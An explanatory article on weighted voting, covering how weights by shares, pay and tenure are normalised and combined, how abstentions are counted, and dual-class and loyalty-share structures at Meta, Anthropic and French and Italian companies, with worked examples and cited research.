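# Weighted voting by shares, pay or time served, and how separate counts are merged into one decision

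## What is a weighted vote, and why make the weights sum to one?

In a weighted vote, some ballots can count for more than others. Each voter has a number, called a weight, and the vote counter multiplies each ballot by the voter's weight before adding up the two sides. One person, one vote is the special case in which all the weights are equal. The most common example of weighted voting is the shareholders' meeting, where a shareholder's weight is the number of ordinary shares they own. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) also gives the examples of member states voting in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and of parliaments where party members always vote together, so that a party with 40 seats acts like a single voter with a weight of 40.

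Groups weight votes by money contributed, pay, time served and other measures. Often more than one of these seems relevant, and the counts can then give different results. Many of the later problems come from small choices in the arithmetic, especially what to divide by.

### Counting one motion

Suppose n voters face a yes-or-no motion, and voter i has a raw amount aᵢ of whatever the group has decided to count, such as shares or years. The voter's normalised weight is that amount divided by everyone's total:

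wᵢ = aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Normalised weights sum to one. The tally is the sum of the weights of everyone who votes yes. The group sets a quota in advance, as a share of the total weight, and a motion passes if the tally reaches it.

"Reaches" is slightly ambiguous. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) uses the standard mathematical definition, under which a motion passes if the yes votes equal or exceed the quota. A simple majority requires slightly more, since exactly half is not enough. In *Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024), a majority has to exceed one half, while a supermajority such as two thirds only has to equal its threshold. The difference matters only when the yes votes exactly equal the threshold, but this does happen in weighted votes among a few people, as an example below will show.

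Within a single tally, multiplying every weight and the quota by the same positive number doesn't change which sets of voters can pass a motion. Mason and Parsley (2011), in *A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting*, give this as the reason they can scale weights to sum to one. If a company splits each share into ten, a holding of 70 out of 100 becomes 700 out of 1,000, and the holder still has 0.70 of the vote.

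Even the ratios between weights can sometimes change without affecting any result. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) has a neat example: weights of 4, 3 and 2 with a quota of 5 pass exactly the same motions as weights of 1, 1 and 1 with a quota of 2, because in both cases any two voters can pass a motion and no single voter can. (Weight is therefore not the same thing as power.)

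With one tally, normalisation is a convenience that lets us read "70 shares" as "70%". It starts to matter when there is a second measure.

### Five people, three measures

An invented firm has five members, Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eve. They hold different numbers of shares, earn different salaries and joined at different times. Pay is in thousands of dollars a year.

| Member | Shares | Weight by shares | Pay | Weight by pay | Years served | Weight by years |
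|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 0.70 | 60 | 0.150 | 7 | 0.35 |
| Ben | 15 | 0.15 | 120 | 0.300 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Cleo | 10 | 0.10 | 90 | 0.225 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Dev | 5 | 0.05 | 80 | 0.200 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Eve | 0 | 0.00 | 50 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Total | 100 | 1.00 | 400 | 1.000 | 20 | 1.00 |

A motion passes a tally only if it gets more than half of the weight. Ana and Ben now vote for a motion, and the other three vote against. By shares, the votes in favor total 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, so the motion passes easily. They total 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 by pay and 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 by years served, so the motion fails both of those tallies.

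The firm can't yet say whether the motion passed, because it has no rule for combining the three results. Everyone voted the same way in each count, and the counts were correct. The firm could average the three sets of weights into one, require a motion to win every count, or require it to win most of them.

### Why raw amounts cannot go into one count

Adding up each person's raw amounts without normalising them is nearly the same as counting pay alone, because Ana's 70 shares then carry only as much weight as 70 dollars of salary. Ana would have 70 for shares, 60,000 for dollars and 7 for years, which makes 60,077. Ben would have 120,017. The whole firm adds up to 400,120, so Ana and Ben together have 45.0% and the motion fails.

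If the bookkeeper instead records pay in thousands of dollars, as the table does, Ana has 70 + 60 + 7 = 137, Ben also has 137, and the firm's total is 520. Together they have 52.7%, so the motion passes. Changing the unit of pay has reversed the decision. Normalised weights prevent this because dividing dollars by dollars leaves a plain number, which is the same whether the payroll is in dollars, thousands of dollars or yen.

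People who build composite indices, such as country rankings based on many indicators, have long dealt with this. *Step 4. Normalisation*, a set of European Commission training slides (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2023), recommends normalising whenever the indicators have different units or differ in how widely they vary. However, JRC's *Step 4*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that different normalisation methods may lead to different rankings.

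The same is true of votes. One common method, min-max, gives the lowest value a score of 0, the highest a score of 1, and the rest scores in between. If the firm did this with pay and then divided by the total, Eve, who earns least, would have no vote. Ana and Ben would have 53.3% of the pay weight instead of 45%, and the motion would pass. Another method, the z-score, measures how far each value lies above or below the average. Average pay in the firm is 80,000 dollars, so Ana and Eve, who earn less, would get negative weights, and a yes from either of them would count against the motion.

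Dividing each person's pay by the total avoids both results because it keeps the ratios, so someone who earns twice as much has twice the vote. That is what "votes in proportion to pay" means. A group that has chosen proportional votes has more or less chosen this method too, although proportional votes may have been the wrong choice.

The three measures still differ in how unequal their weights are after each is divided by its total. Weights by shares run from 0 to 0.70, while weights by pay run only from 0.125 to 0.30, so shares have more influence on an average of the two, even when both count equally. Someone building an index might want to correct for that, but the case for correcting it in a vote seems weaker, because Ana owns most of the firm whatever the units.

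Normalising also makes each person's weight depend on everybody else's amount. If Ben's pay doubled to 240,000 dollars, the payroll would rise to 520,000 and Ana's weight by pay would drop from 0.15 to about 0.115, even though her salary hadn't changed. Because amounts like these change all the time, a voting rule needs a date on which to measure them. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, which covers shareholder votes, lets a company's board set this date between 10 and 60 days before the meeting.

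### Eligible weight and weight cast

All five members voted on the motion above. Suppose instead that Eve abstains, while Ana and Ben still vote yes and Cleo and Dev still vote no. The firm can divide the weight of the yes votes by the eligible weight, meaning the weight of everyone who could have voted, or by the weight cast, meaning the weight of the yes and no votes only.

The pay tally is still 0.45 of the eligible weight, so the motion fails on that basis. But it is 0.45 / 0.875, or 51.4%, of the weight cast, so the motion now passes on that basis. In the tally by years, the weight cast is 0.90, so the motion gets exactly half and fails on a tie. Eve's abstention does not change the share tally, because she has no shares.

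Dividing each voter's weight by the total eligible weight gives an abstention the same effect as a no. Dividing by the total weight cast instead leaves out abstainers and scales up the remaining weights so that they again sum to one. Flater lists four possible sizes for a voting body: all its seats, all its filled seats, the members present, and the members who do not abstain. An abstention differs in effect from a no only under the last of these.

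Company law mostly uses three bases. In *Opinion Granting Summary Judgment for Defendants*, a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, Laster (2024) explains what a shareholder who opposes a proposal has to do under each one.

| What the yes votes are a share of | Effect of abstaining | Effect of staying away | What an opponent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outstanding shares | Same as a no | Same as a no | Nothing |
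| Shares present, in person or by proxy | Same as a no | None | Turn up or send a proxy, then vote no or abstain |
| Votes cast | None | None | Turn up or send a proxy, and vote no |

Delaware uses the middle row for ordinary business unless a company's own rules or another part of the law set a different standard. Elections of directors go to whoever gets the most votes. The case before Laster was about which row applied. Tilray Brands, a cannabis and drinks company, wanted permission to raise its maximum number of common shares from about 1.2 billion to 1.4 billion. In 2023, Delaware had lowered the standard for such changes from a majority of all outstanding shares to a majority of votes cast. A shareholder argued that Tilray's charter had kept the old standard, but the court sided with the company.

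The gap between the two standards is large. A meeting normally needs a quorum, or minimum turnout, of half the shares. A quorum differs from a quota, which is the share of the weight that a motion needs to pass. Laster calculates that with a bare quorum and no abstentions, a change can pass under the new standard with the support of 25.1% of all shares. A company may lower its quorum to one third, which reduces the figure to 16.7%. Abstentions can reduce it further.

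In November 2025 the choice of base decided a Tesla shareholder vote on a nonbinding proposal that the board authorise an investment in xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) reported 1.06 billion votes for the proposal, 916.3 million against, and more than 473 million abstentions. Of the votes for and against, 53.6% were in favour. But Tesla's bylaws treat abstentions as votes against, so support was only about 43% and the proposal failed. Molla, in *Tesla shareholders support Musk much more than Musk’s xAI*, gave support as 38%, which implies a still larger base of roughly 2.8 billion votes.

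Measuring support as a share of all eligible weight stops a small, energetic minority from binding everyone else, so it is a good base for changes that are hard to undo. However, it counts silence as opposition, when the silent voter may be indifferent or may never have looked at the ballot. Measuring support as a share of the weight cast lets people be neutral, but the result then depends on who votes, so the group needs a sensible quorum as protection.

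Requiring a majority of the eligible weight can also leave neither side with a majority. With Eve abstaining, the pay tally has 0.45 in favour and 0.425 against, so both sides fall below half. Flater treats this as evidence that there is no consensus, which is a different result from a rejection. In practice the motion still fails, and the existing arrangement stays in place.

A group with several tallies should at least use the same base for all of them. If the firm divided the yes votes by all eligible weight in the share tally but by only the weight cast in the years tally, an abstention would count as a no in the first and be left out of the second, so the two percentages would not be comparable.

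### One body counted several ways, or several bodies

The firm counts the same five ballots three times. Ana's yes is a yes in every count, and only its weight changes. By contrast, each chamber of a two-chamber parliament has its own members, who vote once, in that chamber only. Amendments to the United States constitution also go to separate bodies, since three quarters of the states must ratify them and each state decides separately.

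Both arrangements can produce a split result. Two chambers can disagree because their members want different things, but the firm's three tallies count the same opinions, so any disagreement between them comes entirely from the weights.

Counting the same ballots several times also rules out some results. Three tallies that can each pass or fail have eight possible patterns, and three separate chambers could produce any of them. The firm can produce only six when all five members vote. A motion that passes by shares and by pay must also pass by years. It needs Ana to pass by shares, because she has 0.70 of that weight. She has only 0.15 of the weight by pay, so a majority by pay needs at least two more members. Ana has 0.35 of the weight by years, and any two other members add at least 0.20, which brings the total to at least 0.55. For similar reasons, a motion that fails by shares and by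 pay must also fail by years.

All of this assumes each member casts one ballot. If the firm gave each member three ballots, Ana could vote yes as an owner and no as an employee, and the three tallies would work much more like three chambers.

Some company decisions require two counts of the same voters with different weights. Before 2023, a Delaware company that wanted to raise the maximum number of shares in one class usually needed a majority of all its outstanding shares and a majority of the shares in that class. Holders of that class counted in both tallies, and other shareholders counted only in the company-wide tally. The class vote gave zero weight to anyone without shares in that class, just as Eve has zero weight when the firm counts by shares.

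## Why do companies give votes to shares, and when do they depart from it?

Under one share, one vote, a shareholder's weight is the fraction of the shares they own. Most companies now use this rule, but in the 19th century most corporations limited the votes of large shareholders, and many gave each shareholder a single vote (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2021, *Shareholders, Managers, and the Informational Efficiency of Voting Mechanisms*). The paper cites the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler, who explain the limits by the fact that shareholders were often customers too. Merchants and farmers often bought shares in a canal, turnpike or bank because they needed to use it, and they feared that one large holder would take control and overcharge them.

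Some companies used a sliding scale, on which larger shareholders needed more shares for each extra vote. The 1791 charter of the first Bank of the United States gave one vote for the first one or two shares, then one for every two shares up to ten, one for every four up to thirty, and so on, up to a maximum of 30 votes.

| Shares held | Votes | Votes per share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
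| 30 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 15 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 |

The voting scale was a compromise. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the bank, thought one vote per share would let a few big holders run it for themselves, while one vote per person would give big holders less say than they deserved.

By the end of the 19th century, one vote per share had become the usual American rule. In 1926 the New York Stock Exchange began refusing to list non-voting common shares, and it mostly required equal votes per share until the 1980s. Since the 1990s the main US exchanges have let a company go public with unequal votes per share, but they don't let it take votes away from existing shareholders later.

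### Ceilings and square roots

Each of these rules gives a holder of s shares f(s) votes. The one-share-one-vote rule is f(s) = s, and the one-person-one-vote rule is f(s) = 1 for anyone with at least one share. A ceiling of c votes is f(s) = min(s, c). A square-root rule is f(s) = √s, so a holder needs four times the shares to get twice the votes.

In the five-person firm, these rules would give the following normalised weights.

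| Member | Shares | One share, one vote | Ceiling of 20 votes | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.474 |
| Ben | 15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.220 |
| Cleo | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.179 |
| Dev | 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.127 |
| Eve | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

Ana can pass any motion alone under one share, one vote, but needs at least one ally under the other two rules.

If a company with 100 shares caps each shareholder at 20 votes, Ana's votes fall from 70 to 20 and the total falls from 100 to 50, so she has 40% of the vote rather than 20%. To keep everyone at or below 30%, the company would have to lower the cap to 11.25 votes, which would also reduce Ben's votes and bring the total down to 37.5.

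Ceilings and square-root rules also reward people for splitting up their holdings. If Ana registered the 70 shares in seven names, ten shares each, the ceiling would not reduce any of their votes, and the square-root rule would give them 7 × √10 = 22.1 votes in total instead of 8.4. A fixed number of votes per share, as in one share, one vote, is the only rule under which splitting or merging holdings never changes the total number of votes. That condition requires f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), where f(x) is the number of votes that x shares carry, so ten shares must carry exactly ten times the votes of one. Alan Miller's axioms for shareholder voting, discussed below, include a similar requirement.

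### The economic case for one share, one vote

A company owes its lenders, workers and suppliers amounts set by contract. Shareholders get what is left, so they gain when the company does a little better and lose when it does a little worse. This gives them a reason to vote for whatever makes the company more valuable. Someone with twice the shares gains or loses twice as much, so on this view votes should be proportional to shares.

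Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart gave a more precise argument in 1988, based on takeovers. They separated the value that a controlling party creates for all shareholders from the private benefits it keeps for itself, such as contracts for its other businesses. A one-share, one-vote rule makes it expensive to buy control just for the private benefits.

Suppose a company is worth $100 million under its present managers. A rival would run it badly, reducing its value to $80 million, but would collect $6 million in private benefits. Suppose too that shareholders won't sell for less than their shares are worth today. With equal votes, the rival has to buy about half the shares, paying $50 million for shares that will be worth $40 million. The $10 million loss is greater than the $6 million in benefits. Now suppose that shares making up a tenth of the company's value carry most of the votes. The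 rival pays $10 million for shares that will be worth $8 million and, after collecting the private benefits, comes out $4 million ahead. The other shareholders lose $18 million.

This result depends on only one side having large private benefits. If both do, a bidding war over high-vote shares may force them to hand some of those benefits to the sellers, and Grossman and Hart found that the company's original owners can then do better with unequal votes. In a model from the same year by Milton Harris and Artur Raviv, one share, one vote with a simple majority puts the better managers in charge, which is best for society. However, a founder selling the company may raise more money by selling the votes and the profits separately, which may leave everyone else worse off.

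The broader argument also depends on shareholders being the ones who bear the gain or loss. When a company is close to bankruptcy, its lenders bear much of that gain or loss, and a worker with skills useful only at that company has a lot to lose at any time. The argument also depends on voters having a financial stake in the company, but someone who borrows shares for the day of the meeting can vote without one.

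In 2008, Grant Hayden and Matthew Bodie challenged another assumption, that shareholders all want the same thing. A founder may care about keeping control, a pension fund about its members' jobs, and an investor who also owns a competitor about the profits of both companies. An investor might also hold contracts that pay out if the share price falls. If shareholders differ this much, the size of a holding doesn't measure how much its owner wants the company to be worth more.

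I think this weakens the case for one share, one vote, but it doesn't show what should replace it. Most shareholders still gain when the share price rises, and no other measure of their interests is as easy to check.

### How votes pool what shareholders know

Even shareholders who want the same thing can disagree about whether a proposal will help. Voting is then a way to combine what they know, and the best-informed shareholder may not be the largest. In Bouton and colleagues' model of this case, a proposal is either good or bad for every shareholder. Each shareholder gets a private, imperfect signal about which it is, and some signals are more accurate than others.

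Suppose that Ben's judgement of a motion is right 70% of the time, while Ana, Cleo and Dev are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. The best way to combine their opinions is to follow Ben unless all three of the others disagree, which gives the right answer 72% of the time. If everyone votes all their shares, Ana decides alone and the firm is right only 60% of the time. If each member can vote all their shares or none, the others do best to abstain and leave it to Ben, for 70%. But if members can vote some of their shares and abstain with the rest, Ben can cast ten votes and the others five each, which produces the best rule exactly. (This works only if the firm divides by the weight cast.)

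Bouton and colleagues prove a general version of this. Decisions improve as shareholders get more ways to divide their votes, regardless of who holds the shares or who is well informed. If votes are fully divisible, how the company distributes them doesn't matter, as long as every shareholder has at least one. They also find that adding or expanding dual-class shares makes decisions worse when votes come only in whole units.

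Real shareholders rarely get this choice. Most vote by proxy, on forms that usually require them to vote all their shares the same way. Fund managers may also worry that abstaining looks like neglecting their duty to clients. Bouton and colleagues cite a finding that mutual and pension funds abstained in only 0.1% of cases.

More accurate voting can also change which proposals reach the meeting. In the second half of the model, a manager sees a signal about a proposal and decides whether to put it to a vote. A manager who shares the shareholders' aims screens proposals less carefully when the vote is accurate, because the shareholders will probably reject a bad one. This makes the average proposal worse, but the benefit of a more accurate vote outweighs that loss.

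The result can reverse when a manager wants the proposal passed even if it is bad but would be embarrassed by a defeat. A less accurate voting rule may be more likely to reject the proposal, so the manager withholds more bad proposals. In some cases this helps shareholders more than accurate voting would. The model therefore supports letting people split their votes, but less strongly where managers control the agenda and fear losing. It also does not answer Hayden and Bodie's objection, because nearly all the shareholders in the model agree on what a good outcome is.

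### Meta: ten votes per share

Dual-class companies give some shares more votes than others, so an investor's share of the votes can differ from their share of the company's value. At Meta, which owns Facebook, ordinary Class A shares carry one vote and Class B shares carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg holds mostly Class B shares, so he has about 61% of the votes with only about 13% of the company's value, according to Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*.

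The arithmetic is simple if one person owns all the high-vote shares and nothing else. With a fraction e of the company's shares and k votes on each, that person's weight is

w = ke / (ke + 1 − e)

For e = 0.13 and k = 10, this gives 1.30 / 2.17, or about 60%, close to Zuckerberg's actual weight. The owner has a majority of the votes whenever e is greater than 1 / (k + 1), or about 9.1% with ten votes a share.

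Zuckerberg's control therefore still depends on keeping a large stake, especially because Class B shares become Class A shares when sold. This became a problem when California proposed a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, which could have forced him to sell many shares. In October 2026 Meta announced a plan to give shareholders one non-voting Class C share for each share they held. Zuckerberg could immediately sell a fifth of his new shares, worth a tenth of his stake, without losing any votes.

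Meta shareholders sued to block Zuckerberg's plan to issue non-voting shares (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). Their lawyers argue that the plan would let him sell billions of dollars of stock and keep control, while other shareholders would gain no influence. Meta replies that the new shares give it more ways to raise money. In November it paused the plan until the court rules, with a hearing due in April 2027, according to *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

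### Anthropic: one share with 50.1% of the vote

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, went further when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It fixed the founders' voting weight regardless of how much of the company they own. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Vote on general matters | Special votes |
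|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the total | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | None | Elects most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | None | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires it | None |

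There is only one Class F share. If the Class A shares together have A votes, the Class F share has 0.501 / 0.499 × A votes, or about 1.004 for each Class A vote. When the company issues more Class A shares, the Class F share automatically gains votes, so new investors can't dilute its voting power.

Suppose all the shares vote and a fraction p of the Class A votes favor a motion. The motion gets 0.501 + 0.499p of the votes if the founders vote yes, which is always a majority, and 0.499p if they vote no, which is always less than half. Class A holders therefore cannot change the result of any simple-majority vote while the founders vote together.

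The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F share, so any four of the seven control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If a fraction p of the Class A votes are in favor, the total in favor is then 0.501p + 0.499p = p, so the Class A holders, who otherwise have no effect on the outcome, decide it. Seven people who all vote yes or no can't tie, so a deadlock would require an abstention, a vacancy or a choice between more than two options.

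The Class T share, which is counted separately, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The founders control the general vote, which elects the other three directors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of one vote, because the trust has no say in general shareholder votes and the founders' 50.1% doesn't count in the election of the trust's directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

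This structure is about as far from one share, one vote as a company can get. The two shares with the most power have no claim on profits, while Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company through Class N shares, which carry no general vote. The structure also removes the protection in Grossman and Hart's argument, because nobody can gain control by buying Class A shares, however badly the company is run.

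Anthropic's defense is that it is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to weigh investors' returns against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. If that purpose matters, votes in proportion to money would favor the wrong goal. The argument seems reasonable, but it supports giving votes to whoever will best protect the purpose, and investors have to trust that the founders and trustees are those people.

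Anthropic kept this structure through the offering. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, left the powers of each class unchanged, and Zinner found the same powers in the final prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion Class A shares sold at $83 each. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock privately, all of it in non-voting Class N shares.

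### How common are unequal votes, and do they hurt value?

In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among the technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. Lichtenberg takes these figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who tracks new listings.

Ritter also found that, since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the difference. Founders of the most promising companies can demand control and still find buyers, so the structure may be more common among companies that would have done well anyway.

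Research on established companies is less favorable. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found in 2010 that American dual-class companies tended to be worth more when insiders had a right to more of the profits, and less when insiders held more of the votes. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in 2009 that chief executives were paid more and made worse acquisitions when the gap between insiders' voting power and their financial stake was wider. Bouton and colleagues note that studies of voting restrictions often find worse performance, but that later work has cast serious doubt on the data behind many of those studies.

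A company's age may explain part of the disagreement. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies were initially valued more highly than similar single-class companies, but the advantage faded in the years after listing. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely likewise found that older dual-class companies did worse than younger ones. This makes sense if a founder's vision is most valuable early on and the harm from being unable to replace the founder grows over time. Ritter's three-year returns therefore cover the period in which unequal votes should look best. The evidence supports temporary control more than permanent control, which is why some companies add expiry clauses.

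### The European Union's rules

European countries have long disagreed about multiple-vote shares, and some banned them. Directive 2024/2810, which the European Union adopted in October 2024, requires every member state to let companies use these shares when first listing on a multilateral trading facility, a trading venue with lighter rules than the main stock exchanges. Many companies on these venues are small. Countries may also allow multiple-vote shares on the main exchanges, but the directive doesn't require them to.

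Countries must also protect the other shareholders. A company needs at least a qualified majority, meaning more than a simple majority, to adopt the structure. Each country must also either cap the ratio between the most and fewest votes per share, or limit the effect of the extra votes on major decisions that need a qualified majority. It can limit that effect by, for example, requiring support from a qualified majority of the capital as well as of the votes.

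A cap on votes per share sets the smallest stake that can control a company. By the formula used for Meta, a limit of ten votes per share, which Germany adopted in 2023, lets someone with just over 9.1% of the shares outvote everyone else. A limit of two would raise that to a third, and a limit of twenty would lower it to about 4.8%.

The directive came into force in December 2024, and member states have until December 5, 2026, to write it into national law.

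## How can a vote grow with time held or time served?

A share usually carries the same number of votes however long someone has held it. Some groups also weight votes by time, which may mean how long a member has held a share, how long they promise to keep it, or how many years they have belonged to the group, regardless of what they own.

For time already held, suppose member i has held aᵢ shares for tᵢ years, and each share carries m(tᵢ) votes after that long. The normalised weight is

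wᵢ = aᵢm(tᵢ) / (a₁m(t₁) + … + aₙm(tₙ))

For promised time, suppose member i agrees not to sell for another rᵢ years, and votes grow in proportion to the promise. Then

wᵢ = aᵢrᵢ / (a₁r₁ + … + aₙrₙ)

For years of membership, shares drop out altogether. If f(tᵢ) is the number of votes a person has after tᵢ years,

wᵢ = f(tᵢ) / (f(t₁) + … + f(tₙ))

In the five-person firm, suppose everyone bought their shares on joining, and each share gains one vote per year held. Suppose also that the firm asks members to promise to keep their shares for a set period, and they choose very different periods.

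| Member | Shares | Years | Weight by time held | Promised lock | Weight by promise | Weight by membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 7 | 0.831 | 6 months | 0.292 | 0.35 |
| Ben | 15 | 2 | 0.051 | 4 years | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Cleo | 10 | 5 | 0.085 | 2 years | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 0.034 | 1 year | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| Eve | 0 | 2 | 0.000 | None | 0.000 | 0.10 |

Counting time held gives Ana even more of the vote and puts Cleo ahead of Ben, who has more shares. Counting promises to keep shares gives Ben half the vote, because Ana wants to be free to sell. Eve has a vote only when the firm counts membership.

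### Double votes in France

Lawyers call it tenure voting when a share gains votes the longer its owner holds it, and they often call such shares loyalty shares. The usual French version gives a share two votes once the same owner has held it for two years. This requires only one class of share, unlike a dual-class structure, and in principle any investor who holds a share long enough can earn the second vote. When the owner sells, the share goes back to one vote, although transfers within a family are usually exempt.

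How much an owner gains depends on what everybody else does. If someone with a fraction e of the shares has earned double votes, and so have the owners of a fraction λ of the other shares, that person's weight is

w = 2e / (2e + (1 + λ)(1 − e))

*Loyalty Voting Structures* (Becht, 2024) gives the example of an owner who holds 30% of the shares and has 46.2% of the votes if nobody else qualifies for extra votes. The owner's portion falls to 36.4% if half of the other shares qualify, and to 30% if they all do. An owner can therefore gain voting weight just because another long-term owner sells. In Europe, companies with these rules must publish their total number of votes every month so that shareholders can work out what percentage they hold.

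In 2014 France made double votes the default for listed companies. The law was partly meant to strengthen long-term investors against speculators. It is known as the Loi Florange, after a town where the steel company ArcelorMittal had decided to close its blast furnaces. Companies that wanted to keep one share, one vote had until the end of March 2016 to change their articles, which took a two-thirds majority.

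Becht, Kamisarenka and Pajuste (2020), in *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting*, followed 104 large listed companies through the change. Double votes were already in place at 59 of them. Of the other 45, 31 voted to keep one share, one vote, with average support of 97.4%, and 14 ended up with double votes. Seven of those 14 held a vote on opting out but fell short of the two thirds needed. The other seven held no vote, and each had a single shareholder with at least a third of the votes, enough to block an opt-out at any turnout.

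That shareholder was often the French state. Before the law, the state would have needed two thirds of the votes cast to introduce double voting at these companies, but afterwards it needed only a third to keep it. The state bought €1.23 billion of extra shares in the carmaker Renault to ensure it could block the opt-out. In companies it controlled, the average gap between its share of the votes and its share of the capital grew from 0.7 to 5.7 percentage points.

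Becht and colleagues also looked at 122 companies that went public in the four years before or after the law. The proportion with double votes rose from 50% before the law to 61% after it, but in so small a sample the difference could be due to chance. They conclude that the default made little difference to what companies chose. That seems right for new companies, whose founders can write the articles of association they want. But the default mattered a great deal for companies that were already listed and had a shareholder who could block a return to the old rule.

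The law does not seem to have made other shareholders more patient. Shares in companies with double votes changed hands about as often as shares in the rest, both before and after the reform. The effect on prices is less clear. *Encouraging Long-Term Shareholders*, by Belot, Ginglinger and Starks, found that share prices fell when companies opted out of double votes and rose when companies adopted them. But a study by Thomas Bourveau, François Brochet and Alexandre Garel found that prices rose after successful votes to opt out. Becht and colleagues distrust such tests because most of the vote results were predictable and the same meetings also decided other things.

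### Why patient funds often miss out

In France and Belgium, an owner earns loyalty votes only by entering the shares in a register under their own name. Most institutions hold shares through banks and brokers in a form that is easy to trade but leaves no record of how long they have owned them. An index fund that holds shares this way may keep them for decades without earning loyalty votes. Converting registered shares back to the tradable form cancels the extra votes, even if the owner doesn't sell.

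Becht shows the effect at Engie, a French energy company that gives double votes to shares held for two years. From 2020 to 2022 the state owned 23.6% of the capital and had at least 33% of the votes. The asset manager BlackRock owned about 4.4% throughout but had about 3.4% of the votes. At Groupe Bruxelles Lambert, a Belgian holding company, the controlling shareholder had 44.3% of the votes with 29.8% of the capital. The formula above gives a maximum of 45.9%, so hardly any other shareholders can have qualified for double votes.

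American companies have a similar problem. They often can't tell who owns shares registered in a broker's name, so they commonly treat those shares as recent purchases. At J.M. Smucker, a food company, shares held for more than four years carry ten votes on certain matters. Becht calculates that two members of the founding family, with 4% of the shares, could cast about 22.6% of the votes on one such matter in 2020.

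Becht concludes that tenure voting is in practice dual-class shares in disguise, and that companies exclude institutions on purpose. The voting figures support the first claim well. The second claim is harder to prove because share registers are much older than the current fashion for loyalty votes, but companies that benefit from the obstacle these registers create for institutions have little reason to remove it.

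### Italy, from two votes to ten

Italy banned shares with extra votes in 1942 and lifted the ban in 2014, after the carmaker Fiat moved its legal home to the Netherlands. The new law let listed companies give a share two votes once the same owner had kept it on a special register for two years. Unlike French companies, Italian ones had to opt in, normally by a two-thirds majority.

*Bolstering Family Control* (Bajo, Barbi and colleagues, 2020) studied 260 listed Italian companies, 49 of which adopted loyalty shares between 2015 and 2019. Families controlled 45 of the 49. Family control raised a company's chance of adopting loyalty shares in a given year by eight or nine percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 4%.

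Most of these families hardly needed the extra votes to win ordinary decisions, since the largest shareholder held 55% of the capital on average when the company adopted the rule. But over the next three years, that shareholder's average stake fell from about 53% to about 48%, while its share of the votes rose. Bajo and colleagues infer that families used loyalty shares to sell some of their stock and spread their risk without giving up control. They found no sign that the families were preparing for acquisitions or new share issues.

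Excluding the largest shareholder, more than 60% of the capital present at the meetings voted against the change. Yet institutions did not sell afterwards, and share prices barely moved. Perhaps investors saw little new harm in giving more votes to a family that already ran the company. The companies that adopted the change were also more profitable than others, which gave investors good reason to stay.

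The extra votes mattered more for decisions that need a two-thirds majority. *Voto plurimo e maggiorato all’indomani della riforma del TUF* (Pollastro, 2026) quotes figures by the economist Massimo Belcredi for 48 companies with loyalty shares. The extra votes raised the proportion of these companies in which the main shareholder controlled the ordinary meeting from 62% to 87%. For the extraordinary meeting, which needs two thirds to decide matters such as changes to the company's articles, it rose from 6% to 51%.

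Supporters of the law had hoped that secure owners would invest more. *10 anni di azioni a voto maggiorato in Italia* (Belcredi, Rigamonti and Signori, 2025) tested this over the law's first ten years, during which 78 companies adopted loyalty shares. It measured changes from the date the extra votes took effect, usually two years after shareholders approved them. Acquisitions, capital spending and share issues did not increase, and performance did not improve. Debt rose, perhaps because owners preferred borrowing to issuing shares that would dilute their control.

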